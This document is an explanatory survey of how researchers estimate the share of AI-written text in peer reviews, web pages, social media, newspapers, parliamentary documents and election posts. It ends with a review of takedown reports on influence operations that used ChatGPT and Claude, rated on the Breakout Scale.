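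The method treats the collection as a mixture in which a fraction α of the sentences follows a model's word habits and the rest follow people's. To learn the human habits, the researchers counted how often each adjective appeared in reviews from before ChatGPT. To learn the model's, they gave a model the conferences' instructions to reviewers, had it review papers, and counted again. From these frequencies they calculated two probabilities for every sentence x: P(x), the probability that a person would produce its particular combination of present and absent adjectives, and Q(x), the probability that the model would. The logarithm of the probability of the whole collection is then

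L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

with the sum running over all the sentences. The estimate is the α that makes L largest, in other words the share of AI text under which the observed sentences are most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

Suppose one word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of the model's, and a researcher finds it in 200 of 10,000 new sentences, or 2%. The best estimate is that the model wrote 10% of the sentences, because 90% × 1% plus 10% × 11% makes 2%. This is the same correction as before, with the word as a very poor detector that has a sensitivity of 11% and a false positive rate of 1%. A large collection makes up for the poor detector. By chance alone, the count of 200 would typically vary by about 14, which moves the estimate by 1.4 percentage points. With only 100 sentences, the estimate would typically be off by 14 points, too much to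 be useful. Using hundreds of adjectives greatly reduces this error.

The method multiplies the probabilities of the adjectives as if each appeared independently, which isn't true of real prose. It also assumes that people still write as they did before 2022, so if they pick up "meticulous" from chatbots, or if the topics change, it will count some human sentences as AI text. Finally, it assumes that the researchers' model and instructions resemble what people really use. Liang and colleagues tested the first two assumptions on mixtures of old human reviews and AI reviews in known proportions. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the truth for two conferences and within 2.4 for a third, whose reviews were not used in training. The best of the classifiers they compared was off by up to 6.2 points on the kind of reviews it was trained on.

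"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimates that between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release was substantially AI-written. The method produces some false positives, since it also attributed 1.6% to 2.4% of the text in reviews from before ChatGPT to AI. It found no significant rise in reviews for the Nature family of journals. Like a watermark, the method measures who worded the text. Having ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar of old reviews barely changed the estimate, but when a model expanded a reviewer's bullet points into full prose, the method counted nearly all of the result as AI-written.

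Some of the same researchers then applied the method outside science. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 models had written or substantially modified about 18% of the text in consumer complaints to a US financial regulator, up to 24% in corporate press releases, just under 10% in small firms' job advertisements and 14% in press releases by United Nations country teams. Most of their estimates for the period before ChatGPT were between 1% and 3%. Growth had slowed by 2024, either because most people who wanted to use AI already did or because newer models' writing had become harder to distinguish from people's. The method can't separate these explanations as long as it is calibrated on text from older models.

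Subtracting the pre-ChatGPT figure can also change a comparison between groups. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists…*, applied the method to two million biomedical papers. The estimated share of AI-written sentences rose from 3.8% before ChatGPT to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in those from English-speaking ones. The two groups differ by 2.2 points in the later shares but by 4.1 points in the increases.

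Another way to avoid judging single texts is to track a detector's average score over time. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared average scores before and after ChatGPT's release, which cancels out the detector's baseline score for human writing. The paper estimated the relative rise in AI-written posts at 2% to 3%. It gives no overall share, because that would require the researchers' sample of AI posts to represent all AI text on Reddit.

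### Choices that move the answer

Two studies of Common Crawl in the summer of 2026 used the same open detector, but Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages and Visokay and colleagues on 33%. Pew did not correct for detector errors, but this explains little of the gap, since correcting its 10% with a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 73% gives about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also left out failed captures and pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which together made up 42% of the archive. If Pew's sample had included all of these and counted them as human text, dropping them would raise its corrected estimate to about 22%. Much of the remaining difference may come from how heavily a model had to edit a page before it counted. Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5%, so Visokay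 and colleagues probably set the detector to flag lighter signs of AI.

A collection that includes old material will contain a smaller share of AI text than one with only new material. In Pew Research Center's July 2026 sample, 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, and Pew cautions that they are not a random subset of the web.

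Detectors need enough words, so researchers discard short texts. Gueorguieva and colleagues dropped everything under 70 tokens, about 50 words, so their 8.2% figure covers only candidates' longer posts on X. It excludes one-line slogans, where AI text could be more or less common.

The share of text written by AI can differ from the share of documents that contain any AI text. Atkinson and O'Bryan averaged the fraction of each document that Pangram flagged, and got 7% for the Chinese sources and 5% for the American ones in 2026. This measure gives 10% whether a ministry has a model write a tenth of every document or all of one document in ten. Counting documents that contain any AI text would give 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. The mixture method also estimates a share of text, so its 18% of complaint text does not mean that 18% of complainants used AI.

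**Partial AI use.** Gueorguieva and colleagues counted texts that Pangram labelled "mixed" as AI text, though a stricter study might count only those labelled "AI". Counting mixed texts catches more of the real AI use but also produces more errors. In the study of admissions essays, one detector's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed essays and accepted less confident verdicts. Researchers who use the looser rule therefore need to test it on texts written before ChatGPT, and can't rely on the error rate that the detector's maker published for the stricter rule.

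Common Crawl has no view counts, so Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. PageRank can stand in for exposure because it approximates how much time someone following links at random would spend on each site. In August 2026, AI text was on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the European Union's site and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% in the least central group, which includes small businesses and personal sites. Over the whole study period, the most central group held about 4% of pages but 30% of PageRank, and the least central group held 38% of pages but 21% of PageRank. For these two groups alone, AI text would be on about 26% of pages, but on about 18% of the pages seen by someone following links at random. Real readers don't follow links at random, and they spend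 much of their time in apps and on social networks that Common Crawl largely doesn't cover.

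## How much AI text appears in public and political writing

Worry about undisclosed AI text in public debate usually starts from the premise that there is a lot of it. Researchers have looked for AI text in web pages, social media feeds, newspapers, parliamentary documents and election posts, and their estimates of its share range from about 1% to over 40%. The highest estimates mostly come from collections with little political content.

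### Web pages

Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2021 to July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10% of pages showed signs of AI writing, up from about 1% in 2021, when nearly all such pages must have been flagged by mistake.

Pew also counted some stylistic habits, which doesn't require a detector. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" was nearly three times as frequent. The frequency of a list of words that models tend to use, such as "delve" and "tapestry", had also more than doubled by early 2024, but it has hardly changed since, while the share of flagged pages kept climbing. Newer models may use those words less, and searching for them will miss much of the recent growth in AI text.

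Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew's share rises to 35%. Pew notes that *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026) also found 35% among newly published websites saved by the Internet Archive. The match is weaker support than it seems, because Dolezal's figure covers new sites in 2025, while Pew's covers dated pages from more than three years. According to askhoma's *The Pope’s Warnings About AI Were AI-Generated, a Detection Tool Claims*, Dolezal's team also used Pangram's tools, so both studies would share any blind spot in those tools.

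The share may be higher among new articles. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) describes the marketing firm Graphite's analysis of articles of at least 100 words. AI text made up 36% of them within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since January 2025. Graphite also found that AI articles do much worse than human ones in search results, so their share of what people read is probably well below half.

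Visokay and colleagues, who corrected for detector errors and included every language, estimate that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite's plateau can't fully explain this acceleration, because if half of all new pages were AI text every year, the total would rise towards 50% more and more slowly as new pages replaced old ones. AI text is probably still becoming more common on new pages other than articles, such as shop listings and company sites.

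The estimate is least certain outside English. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text makes up 17.0% of pages with no English, about half the share on English-only pages. Their main detector catches only about a third of AI text in other languages, so the figure depends heavily on the correction for detector error.

Little of this text has anything to do with public debate. The two least-connected groups of websites account for about four fifths of the growth since the end of 2021. Visokay and colleagues' examples from these groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant.

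Government and university sites have much less AI text than commercial sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate 5.8% for pages on .gov addresses and 6.1% on .edu, against 29.5% on .com. Most of the gap remains after they control for language, page length and the sites' position on the web. Pew's figure for .gov is about 1%, but in the first half of 2026 it came from 669 pages, of which the detector flagged about five. Visokay and colleagues also corrected for AI text that their detectors missed, which raises a low figure considerably. Both studies found the highest share on .com and the lowest shares on .gov and .edu.

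### Social media feeds

Pangram has tried to measure how much AI text people come across online. Its browser extension, released in April 2026, checks posts on LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit as users scroll past them. By July, when Pangram reported its findings, users who agreed to share their results had given it data on 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* gives the average AI rate as 13.8%.

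The average depends on which sites the volunteers visited, so the figures for each platform are more useful. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reproduces Pangram's chart of posts that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated. On LinkedIn, they made up 30% of posts with 50 to 250 words and 41% of longer ones. The figures were 28% and 31% on Medium, 9% and 29% on X, and 3% and 13% on Reddit. Substack was the only platform where the share was lower among longer posts (10%, compared with 12% of shorter ones).

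Press reports on X differ because Pangram published two sets of numbers. The 29% figure covers all X posts longer than 250 words, and 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* rounds it to roughly a third. The other set covers articles, X's separate format for long pieces. Pangram classified 23.9% of articles as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as mixed or AI-assisted. Together, these make up Pangram's headline figure that "nearly half of X/Twitter articles contained AI writing", which appears in the extract beSpacific published as *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*. That figure isn't directly comparable with LinkedIn's 41%, which uses a different counting rule.

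Pangram found more AI text on LinkedIn, where people use their real names and employers can see their posts, than on Reddit, where most users are anonymous. LinkedIn also used to offer an AI writing tool in the box where users type their posts. On Reddit, 98.1% of replies were human-written. The share was much lower for posts that start a discussion, 11.6% of which were AI text.

The sample consists of volunteers who cared enough about AI writing to install a detector. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that this makes the results a "lower bound", since such people are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but people who install AI detectors may also work in technology, marketing or publishing and follow others who do, which could bias the results upward. It is unclear from the data which effect is larger. Pangram also sells detectors, so it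 benefits when people think AI text is everywhere. The independent tests of its accuracy are reassuring about the flags, but they don't measure whether these users' feeds are typical.

Pangram counted each post once, regardless of how many of its users saw it, so the survey does not measure exposure. The company also gave no breakdown by subject, so the political share of the 13.8% is unknown.

### Newspapers

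Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The AI-text detector Pangram classified 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 4.0% as mixed, about 9.1% in total after rounding. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

The gap between large and small papers remained but was smaller when Russell and colleagues gave each paper equal weight, regardless of how many articles it had. The figures were then 5.0% for the very large papers and 8.5% for the others. The researchers could match only about half of the newspapers to circulation data, most of it from 2019.

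Ownership seems to matter as much as size. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own chains of local papers, both had rates of AI use above 15%, while Hearst and the owner of the *Washington Post* were below 1%. Advance Publications, which owns several large regional news sites, used AI in 81% of its weather reports. Rates were among the lowest for contentious subjects, at 4.3% for war and conflict and 5.2% for crime and justice. The rate was 31.0% for articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish. Machine translation probably doesn't explain this, since Pangram seldom flagged human-written articles that had been machine-translated.

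In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* as AI text, compared with 0.71% of those papers' other articles. The difference was largest at the *Post* (5.51% against 0.55%) and smallest at the *Times* (2.94% against 1.80%). The share for opinion pieces had been 0.1% in late 2022. Only 5 of the 5,029 pieces from before December 2022 were flagged, so false positives can't account for the increase.

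Most of the flagged pieces came from guest writers. Staff columnists had rates below 0.5%, while politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. Some of them had all their pieces flagged. Russell and colleagues name senators, governors and Nobel laureates among the flagged writers. Guests have no newsroom to help with the draft and may have left it to an assistant or press office, which may have used a model. Pangram labelled 86.5% of the flagged pieces as mixed, so how much a model contributed to them is unknown.

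Almost none of the 200 flagged articles in the team's audit disclosed any AI use. Two of the newspapers that published them have public policies banning AI writing entirely. One of these, the student-run *Michigan Daily*, allows editors to fire anyone who uses it. A flag isn't proof, and an editor might know of an innocent explanation, but the flags suggest that a public ban doesn't guarantee that articles are free of AI writing.

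Some AI text also gets into newspapers without the reporter's knowledge. Pangram labelled one *Calexico Chronicle* article human-written, but a quotation in it about a school grant appeared to be AI text that the person quoted had sent in. Detectors that judge whole articles will usually miss such quotations, and a disclosure rule for reporters wouldn't cover them.

The main limitation is that Russell and colleagues could collect articles only from newspaper sites with working news feeds, and that regional and local papers dominate the sample. The data are also more than a year old. If opinion pages have followed the rest of the web, their share of AI text has risen since.

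### Parliaments

Suvanto and colleagues examined 4,209 written statements from the UK parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish parliament, all from 2021 or later. Most written statements are announcements by ministers, and motions are proposals by members of parliament. Both are useful to study because their public records are complete and go back well before ChatGPT. The team left out Swedish motions shorter than 2,000 characters.

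The share of flagged texts rose earlier in Sweden than in Britain. When the classifier judged each Swedish motion as a whole, it flagged 0.03% in the 2021–22 session, 0.1% in 2022–23, 1.9% in 2023–24, 4.7% in 2024–25, and 6.5% in 2025–26. The British share stayed below 0.3% until the end of 2025, then jumped to 2.1% in the first four months of 2026. The share of texts with at least one flagged paragraph was 9.4% in Sweden in 2025–26 and 15.5% in Britain in 2026.

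Britain's jump is based on very few documents. The 4,209 statements cover five years and four months, or about 260 every four months, so 2.1% is five or six statements. That is more than the classifier's error rate on older texts would produce by chance, so there probably was a real change, but with so few statements it could easily be half or twice as large. The Swedish result for 2025–26 is much firmer because it is based on well over a hundred motions and a steady four-year rise.

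The classifier may also have missed AI text in both countries. Suvanto and colleagues didn't train it on drafts that a person wrote and a model improved, and the AI text they did use came only from Gemini and GPT-5 mini for Britain and only from Gemini for Sweden. The figures for whole documents are more likely to be too low than too high.

None of the British or Swedish texts disclosed the use of a model. The team searched every document for chatbot names and related terms, and read each text that contained one. A member could have disclosed it elsewhere, such as on a website, but a reader of the document wouldn't know. The Swedish share is close to the 5% and 7% of text that Atkinson and O'Bryan found in American and Chinese government sources.

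### Election posts and fact-checked claims

*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of an election, though it describes an earlier generation of models. It analysed 24.7 million posts about the American presidential election from July to September 2024. A neural classifier trained on posts from the 2020 election and on imitations by four models flagged 1.37% of the posts as AI text. GPT-4o classified 12.33% of the images as AI-generated.

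Chen and colleagues also report that about 3% of those who shared text were behind 80% of the AI text. The 3% must refer to all 3.1 million accounts in the data, which makes about 93,000 accounts, more than half of the 171,000 with any flagged post. The figure therefore doesn't show that a small group of propagandists produced most of the AI text. The 3% can't refer only to the accounts with flagged posts, which had about 339,000 such posts in total. If 3% of them had written 80% of the posts, the other 166,000 accounts would have had only 68,000 posts between them, though each had at least one. On average, an account with flagged posts had two.

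The flagged posts were therefore spread thinly over many accounts, and they may not have been AI text. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. A classifier with that score could easily have a false positive rate of 1.4%, which means it would flag 1.4% of posts even if none were AI text. Chen and colleagues didn't check this by running it on a large set of older posts. They also set no minimum length, although detectors make the most mistakes on short posts. The result suggests that AI text, at least the kind the classifier could recognise, was rare among election posts in 2024.

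Of the 1% of accounts whose flagged posts other people reposted most, 77 were right-leaning and 74 left-leaning. These accounts looked more automated than the rest, and X had suspended ten of them.

*Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of a rise towards election day, though from a smaller sample of up to 10,000 posts a month from the same kind of data. It combined two classifiers and flagged a post only if one classified it as AI text with certainty and the other didn't firmly classify it as human. The flagged share was 0.44% at the start and 2.39%, or a little over 200 posts, in the first days of November 2024. The classifiers and the platform stayed the same, so a constant error rate can't explain the increase.

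The same team looked for AI text in multilingual social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. The share their classifiers flagged rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in the early months of 2024. Because hardly anyone published AI text in 2021, the 0.93% is mostly error, and people probably wrote about half of the posts flagged in 2023. Macko and colleagues argue that at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts were AI text, because at least 93% of their classifiers' flags were correct in tests. But about half or more of the test texts were AI-written, and flags are much less reliable where AI text is rare.

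The combined classifiers also make the opposite error, missing about half of the AI texts in a test set of social media posts. Correcting for both errors with the method from the previous section gives about 1.9% for 2023, so the published figure is roughly right, but only because the two errors happen to cancel out.

Polish and French posts had the highest rates, at 4.7% and 4.2%. Without figures for the same languages before 2022, it's hard to tell whether Polish and French speakers used models more or the classifiers were less accurate in those languages. French also stood out in a collection of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, with over 10% flagged, compared with about 4.7% in English and under 0.5% in Arabic. For Arabic, though, the team did not let one of the two classifiers flag a post by itself, even when it was certain, because it made too many mistakes. That alone would lower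 the Arabic count.

The main weakness is the choice of posts. Fact-checkers pick viral and suspicious claims, so their archive is weak evidence about ordinary political talk. It also can't show that false posts contain AI text more often than true ones. Of the posts rated false, 1.36% were flagged, compared with 0.76% of those rated true. But only 786 posts were rated true, so the second figure represents six flagged posts.

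The best figures for newer elections cover candidates. Gueorguieva and colleagues found AI text in 7.6% of the US campaign material they sampled, and in a slightly higher share of the candidates' posts on X. There seems to be no comparable count of ordinary users' posts about the 2025 or 2026 elections.

### Why the figures run from 1% to over 40%

| Study | Texts and period | Detector | Shortest text counted | What counts as AI text | Share |
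|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English web pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | None stated | AI-written or substantially edited | 10% (35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release) |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | 500 characters | AI-written or edited | 24%, corrected for errors |
| The Decoder | LinkedIn posts in volunteers' feeds, April–June 2026 | Pangram 3 | 50 words | Fully AI-written | 30% up to 250 words, 41% above |
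| The Decoder | X posts in the same feeds | Pangram 3 | 50 words | Fully AI-written | 9% up to 250 words, 29% above |
| The Decoder | Reddit posts and replies in the same feeds | Pangram 3 | 50 words | Fully AI-written | 3% up to 250 words, 13% above |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Pangram 2.0 | None stated | Fully AI-written or mixed | 9.1% |
| Russell and colleagues | Opinion pieces in three national papers, summer 2025 | Pangram 2.0 | None stated | Fully AI-written or mixed | 4.6% |
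| Suvanto and colleagues | Swedish motions, 2025–26 | Own linear classifier | 2,000 characters | Whole text flagged, or any paragraph | 6.5%, or 9.4% |
| Suvanto and colleagues | UK written statements, January–April 2026 | Own linear classifier | None for whole texts | Whole text flagged, or any paragraph | 2.1%, or 15.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | X posts on the US election, July–September 2024 | Own neural classifier | None stated | Flagged as AI-written | 1.4% |
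| Macko and colleagues | Fact-checked social media posts, 2023 | Two neural classifiers combined | None stated | Flagged with high confidence | 1.9% |

The measured share of AI text can triple with post length. On X, Pangram flagged 9% of shorter posts and 29% of longer ones over the same months. People seldom use a model to write a one-line reply, and models tend to write at length. Detectors also find AI text more easily in long texts, which may explain part of the difference.

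The share of AI text can differ even more between platforms. Among posts of 50 to 250 words, it was ten times as high on LinkedIn as on Reddit. A figure for "social media" as a whole is therefore not a reliable estimate for political discussion, much of which takes place in replies.

The share of AI text also depends on the year. In the Swedish parliament it rose from almost nothing to 6.5% in four years, and in the opinion pages of the three national papers it rose from 0.1% in late 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. The figures for X, 1.4% of election posts in 2024 and 9% of short posts in 2026, don't establish that AI text on the platform grew sixfold, because the earlier study included very short posts, covered only the election, and used a different detector. Some of the increase is surely real, but the two figures can't show how much.

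Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from how they count AI text. The British figure is seven times higher when one AI-written paragraph is enough for a text to count, and the share for X articles nearly doubles when texts that mix human and AI writing are included.

The figures for the web, feeds, newspapers, American campaigns and governments all rely mainly on Pangram's models. If Pangram misses some kind of AI text, such as text that imitates a particular writer, all of these studies will miss it too. The parliamentary, election and fact-checking studies use their own classifiers, but these were trained on imitations by only a few models. No one has run all of these detectors on the same political texts.

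### What nobody has measured

The common worry is about AI text that is political, undisclosed and widely seen, and each study covers only some of this. The web and feed surveys don't separate political text from other material, such as pizza menus and career advice. The parliamentary and election studies are about politics but don't count readers. Pangram's survey of feeds comes closest to measuring what people see, but it counted each post once, however many people saw it, and didn't check whether authors had disclosed using AI.

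Antonakaki and Ioannidis have political posts from Telegram and Reddit with their view counts or scores, but they chose not to judge which posts a model wrote. Exposed influence campaigns provide known AI text and some record of its audience, but only for operators who got caught.

Opinion pages in the big national newspapers meet the three conditions better than anything else on the list, because more than half of the pieces in Russell and colleagues' collection were about politics and government, the papers have millions of readers, and almost none of the AI use was disclosed. Multiplying the 4.56% by the 3,420 pieces published that summer gives 156 flagged pieces in three months, or fewer than two a day across the three papers. About 21 of these were fully AI-written. That is far fewer than the millions of AI-written web pages, but a single opinion piece may have had more readers than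 a thousand of those pages together. This comparison is a guess, since the study has no readership figures for individual pieces.

A project with data held at Rutgers University may let researchers compare the audiences of AI and human posts directly. According to the Chrome Web Store listing for *Social AI Feed Detector*, participants install an extension that reads posts of 250 characters or more in their X and LinkedIn feeds, uses Pangram to classify them, and records how many people have responded to each. To answer the question about politics, researchers would still have to sort the posts by subject and check which authors had disclosed their use of AI.

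## What exposed influence campaigns show about scale and reach

When a company bans the people behind an influence operation, it often publishes a takedown report on who they were, what they produced and how far it spread. These reports can identify AI text more reliably than any survey of posts, because a company that runs a language model can match a published post to the request that produced it and doesn't need a detector. But the reports cover only operations that somebody caught.

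### Who publishes takedown reports, and what each can see

Social media platforms published such reports first. Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Google (the owner of YouTube) and TikTok regularly describe networks of fake accounts they have removed. OpenAI began publishing reports in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025.

A platform can see the accounts in a network, who follows them, and how many people view and share their posts, but it usually can't tell whether a model wrote the text. A model developer sees the requests, the drafts and sometimes the operators' plans, but loses track of the text once it leaves the service. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators rely on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting to learn what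 happened after publication. The audience figures in developers' reports are therefore mostly the public counts beneath posts.

Anthropic found most of its influence cases by monitoring user requests for signs of campaign work. It found an operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenary networks, and one in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an August case in which the company started with some AI-written social media posts and found the fake research institute that they promoted.

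OpenAI shared what it knew about that case with Meta. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also reported that the operators had tried to plant fake papers by invented authors on sites where academics share research, which OpenAI didn't mention in its account.

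Operators also reveal identifying details in their conversations with AI models. Some Iranian users hid their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from), but repeatedly told Claude which city and institution they worked in. Social media platforms would not have had this evidence because they don't see these conversations.

### The Breakout Scale

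Both developers rate operations on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, a researcher on influence operations who later joined OpenAI, proposed it in 2020 in a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It has six categories:

1. The content stays on one platform, within one community.
2. The content appears on several platforms but stays within the operators' own circles, or it breaks out into new communities on a single platform.
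3. The content appears on several platforms, and real users outside those circles pick it up.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence.

The categories describe the route content took, so a higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. A rumour that one small newspaper repeats is in Category Four, while a video that a million people watch on a single platform could be in Category Two. One success can also move a whole operation into a higher category, even if nobody noticed the rest of its output. The categories also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

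A campaign's rating depends on the evidence investigators have at the time. In October 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged. The operation's videos featured an AI newsreader. According to the same update, its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. Its TikTok videos had between 87 and 63,300 views each.

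Follower counts can mislead too. In another case, OpenAI found that the X account Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers. Someone had opened the account under a different name in 2014, posted for three days and abandoned it until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of hijacked accounts, so most of the followers probably never chose to follow a news outlet.

The boundary between Categories Two and Three is especially loose, so the difference between the two ratings is weak evidence about reach. OpenAI describes Three as activity on multiple platforms "with some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". Anthropic gave a Bangladeshi operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those channels. It gave a Two to a Malaysian operation with a similar lack of breakout.

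### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic describes nine influence operations, whose targets were spread over six continents. The table lists them in order of their ratings.

| Operation | Size or output | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister and attacking the opposition | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | About 70 sites, at least 8,913 articles, more than 250 commenting accounts | Two |
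| Turkish technology firm's election platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | More than 500 social media channels searched for people to target | Two |
| Fake news supporting a Bangladeshi party | 29 Claude accounts, at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | Three |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Paid promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Three |
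| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | Four |
| Staff and contractors producing content for Russian state media | Four Claude accounts | Not rated |

The French agency, LKM Company, had the largest count of published text. It ran what investigators call influence as a service, changing political sides according to who paid. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' reports, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. The articles appeared in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters. In September 2025 the sites published almost identical pieces about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three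 minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region.

The agency designed its nearly 9,000 articles to rank well in search engines, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement. Anthropic says it disrupted the network before the network could build an authentic audience, so the low engagement may partly reflect the ban. However, the agency registered the sites' addresses in mid-2025 and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had some months to find readers.

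The Malaysian case shows why reach excludes an operator's own accounts. Dashboards in the operators' own software reported millions of likes and views for a senior official, but they were counting activity by fake accounts. Anthropic couldn't verify these figures. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

Text reached the most real people when it went through broadcasters and state media with existing audiences. In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that, according to All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded in 2017. Local news outlets carried some of the content, and the operators arranged for some of it to reach the national broadcaster. Anthropic gives no listener figures, so the rating of Four reflects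 where the content went.

The Russian state media cases were similar. Individual staff and contractors used Claude to turn news, polling data and Telegram posts into articles, captions and voiceover scripts for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. Anthropic matched this output to published material ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that aired, but couldn't tell what share of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

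The exiled Iranian opposition network also used television and satellite radio, yet Anthropic gave it a Two because the content stayed on the group's own outlets and accounts that amplified them. The station in Bangui was arguably the operation's own outlet as well, but other local outlets carried the material, which justifies the higher rating.

Mass reach can also be the wrong measure, because some messages need only a small audience of the right people. This was true of the thousand letters to one legislator, and of the testimony that the campaign linked to the Emirates wrote for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic couldn't confirm whether the testimony had reached that audience, and it would register on the Breakout Scale only if it led to wide public attention or a change in policy.

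### OpenAI's cases in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, contains an informal test of whether AI text attracts readers. Some AI-written posts had tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch had almost none. The operators had used the same model in the same way for all of them, so OpenAI concluded that the difference probably came mainly from the popularity of the accounts that published the posts, not from the AI writing. Posts weren't assigned to accounts at random, and the more popular accounts may have received better material, but it would be hard to explain such large differences by wording alone.

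In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the people running these accounts worked for a private company that had provincial governments as clients. The second group posted cartoons and comments against American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout for the first group and put the second in Category One. Most of the posts it identified had little or no observable engagement.

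In the more elaborate August case, operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an Israeli expert community and published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. The posts were AI-generated, but OpenAI's models did not write the institute's articles. In a sample of 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The institute listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts as affiliates, none of whom had heard of it.

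The institute's posts typically had few views, but Telegram channels connected to the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. The copied articles were at least as important to the deception as the AI text, because they made the institute that the posts linked to look respectable.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October, covers two operations that got further. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI rated the Iranian operation Four and the Russian one Five, while few of the campaigns it tracks rate above Two.

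The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the earliest dated from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, an average of six or seven a month. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, draft their pitches and write batches of social media comments. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

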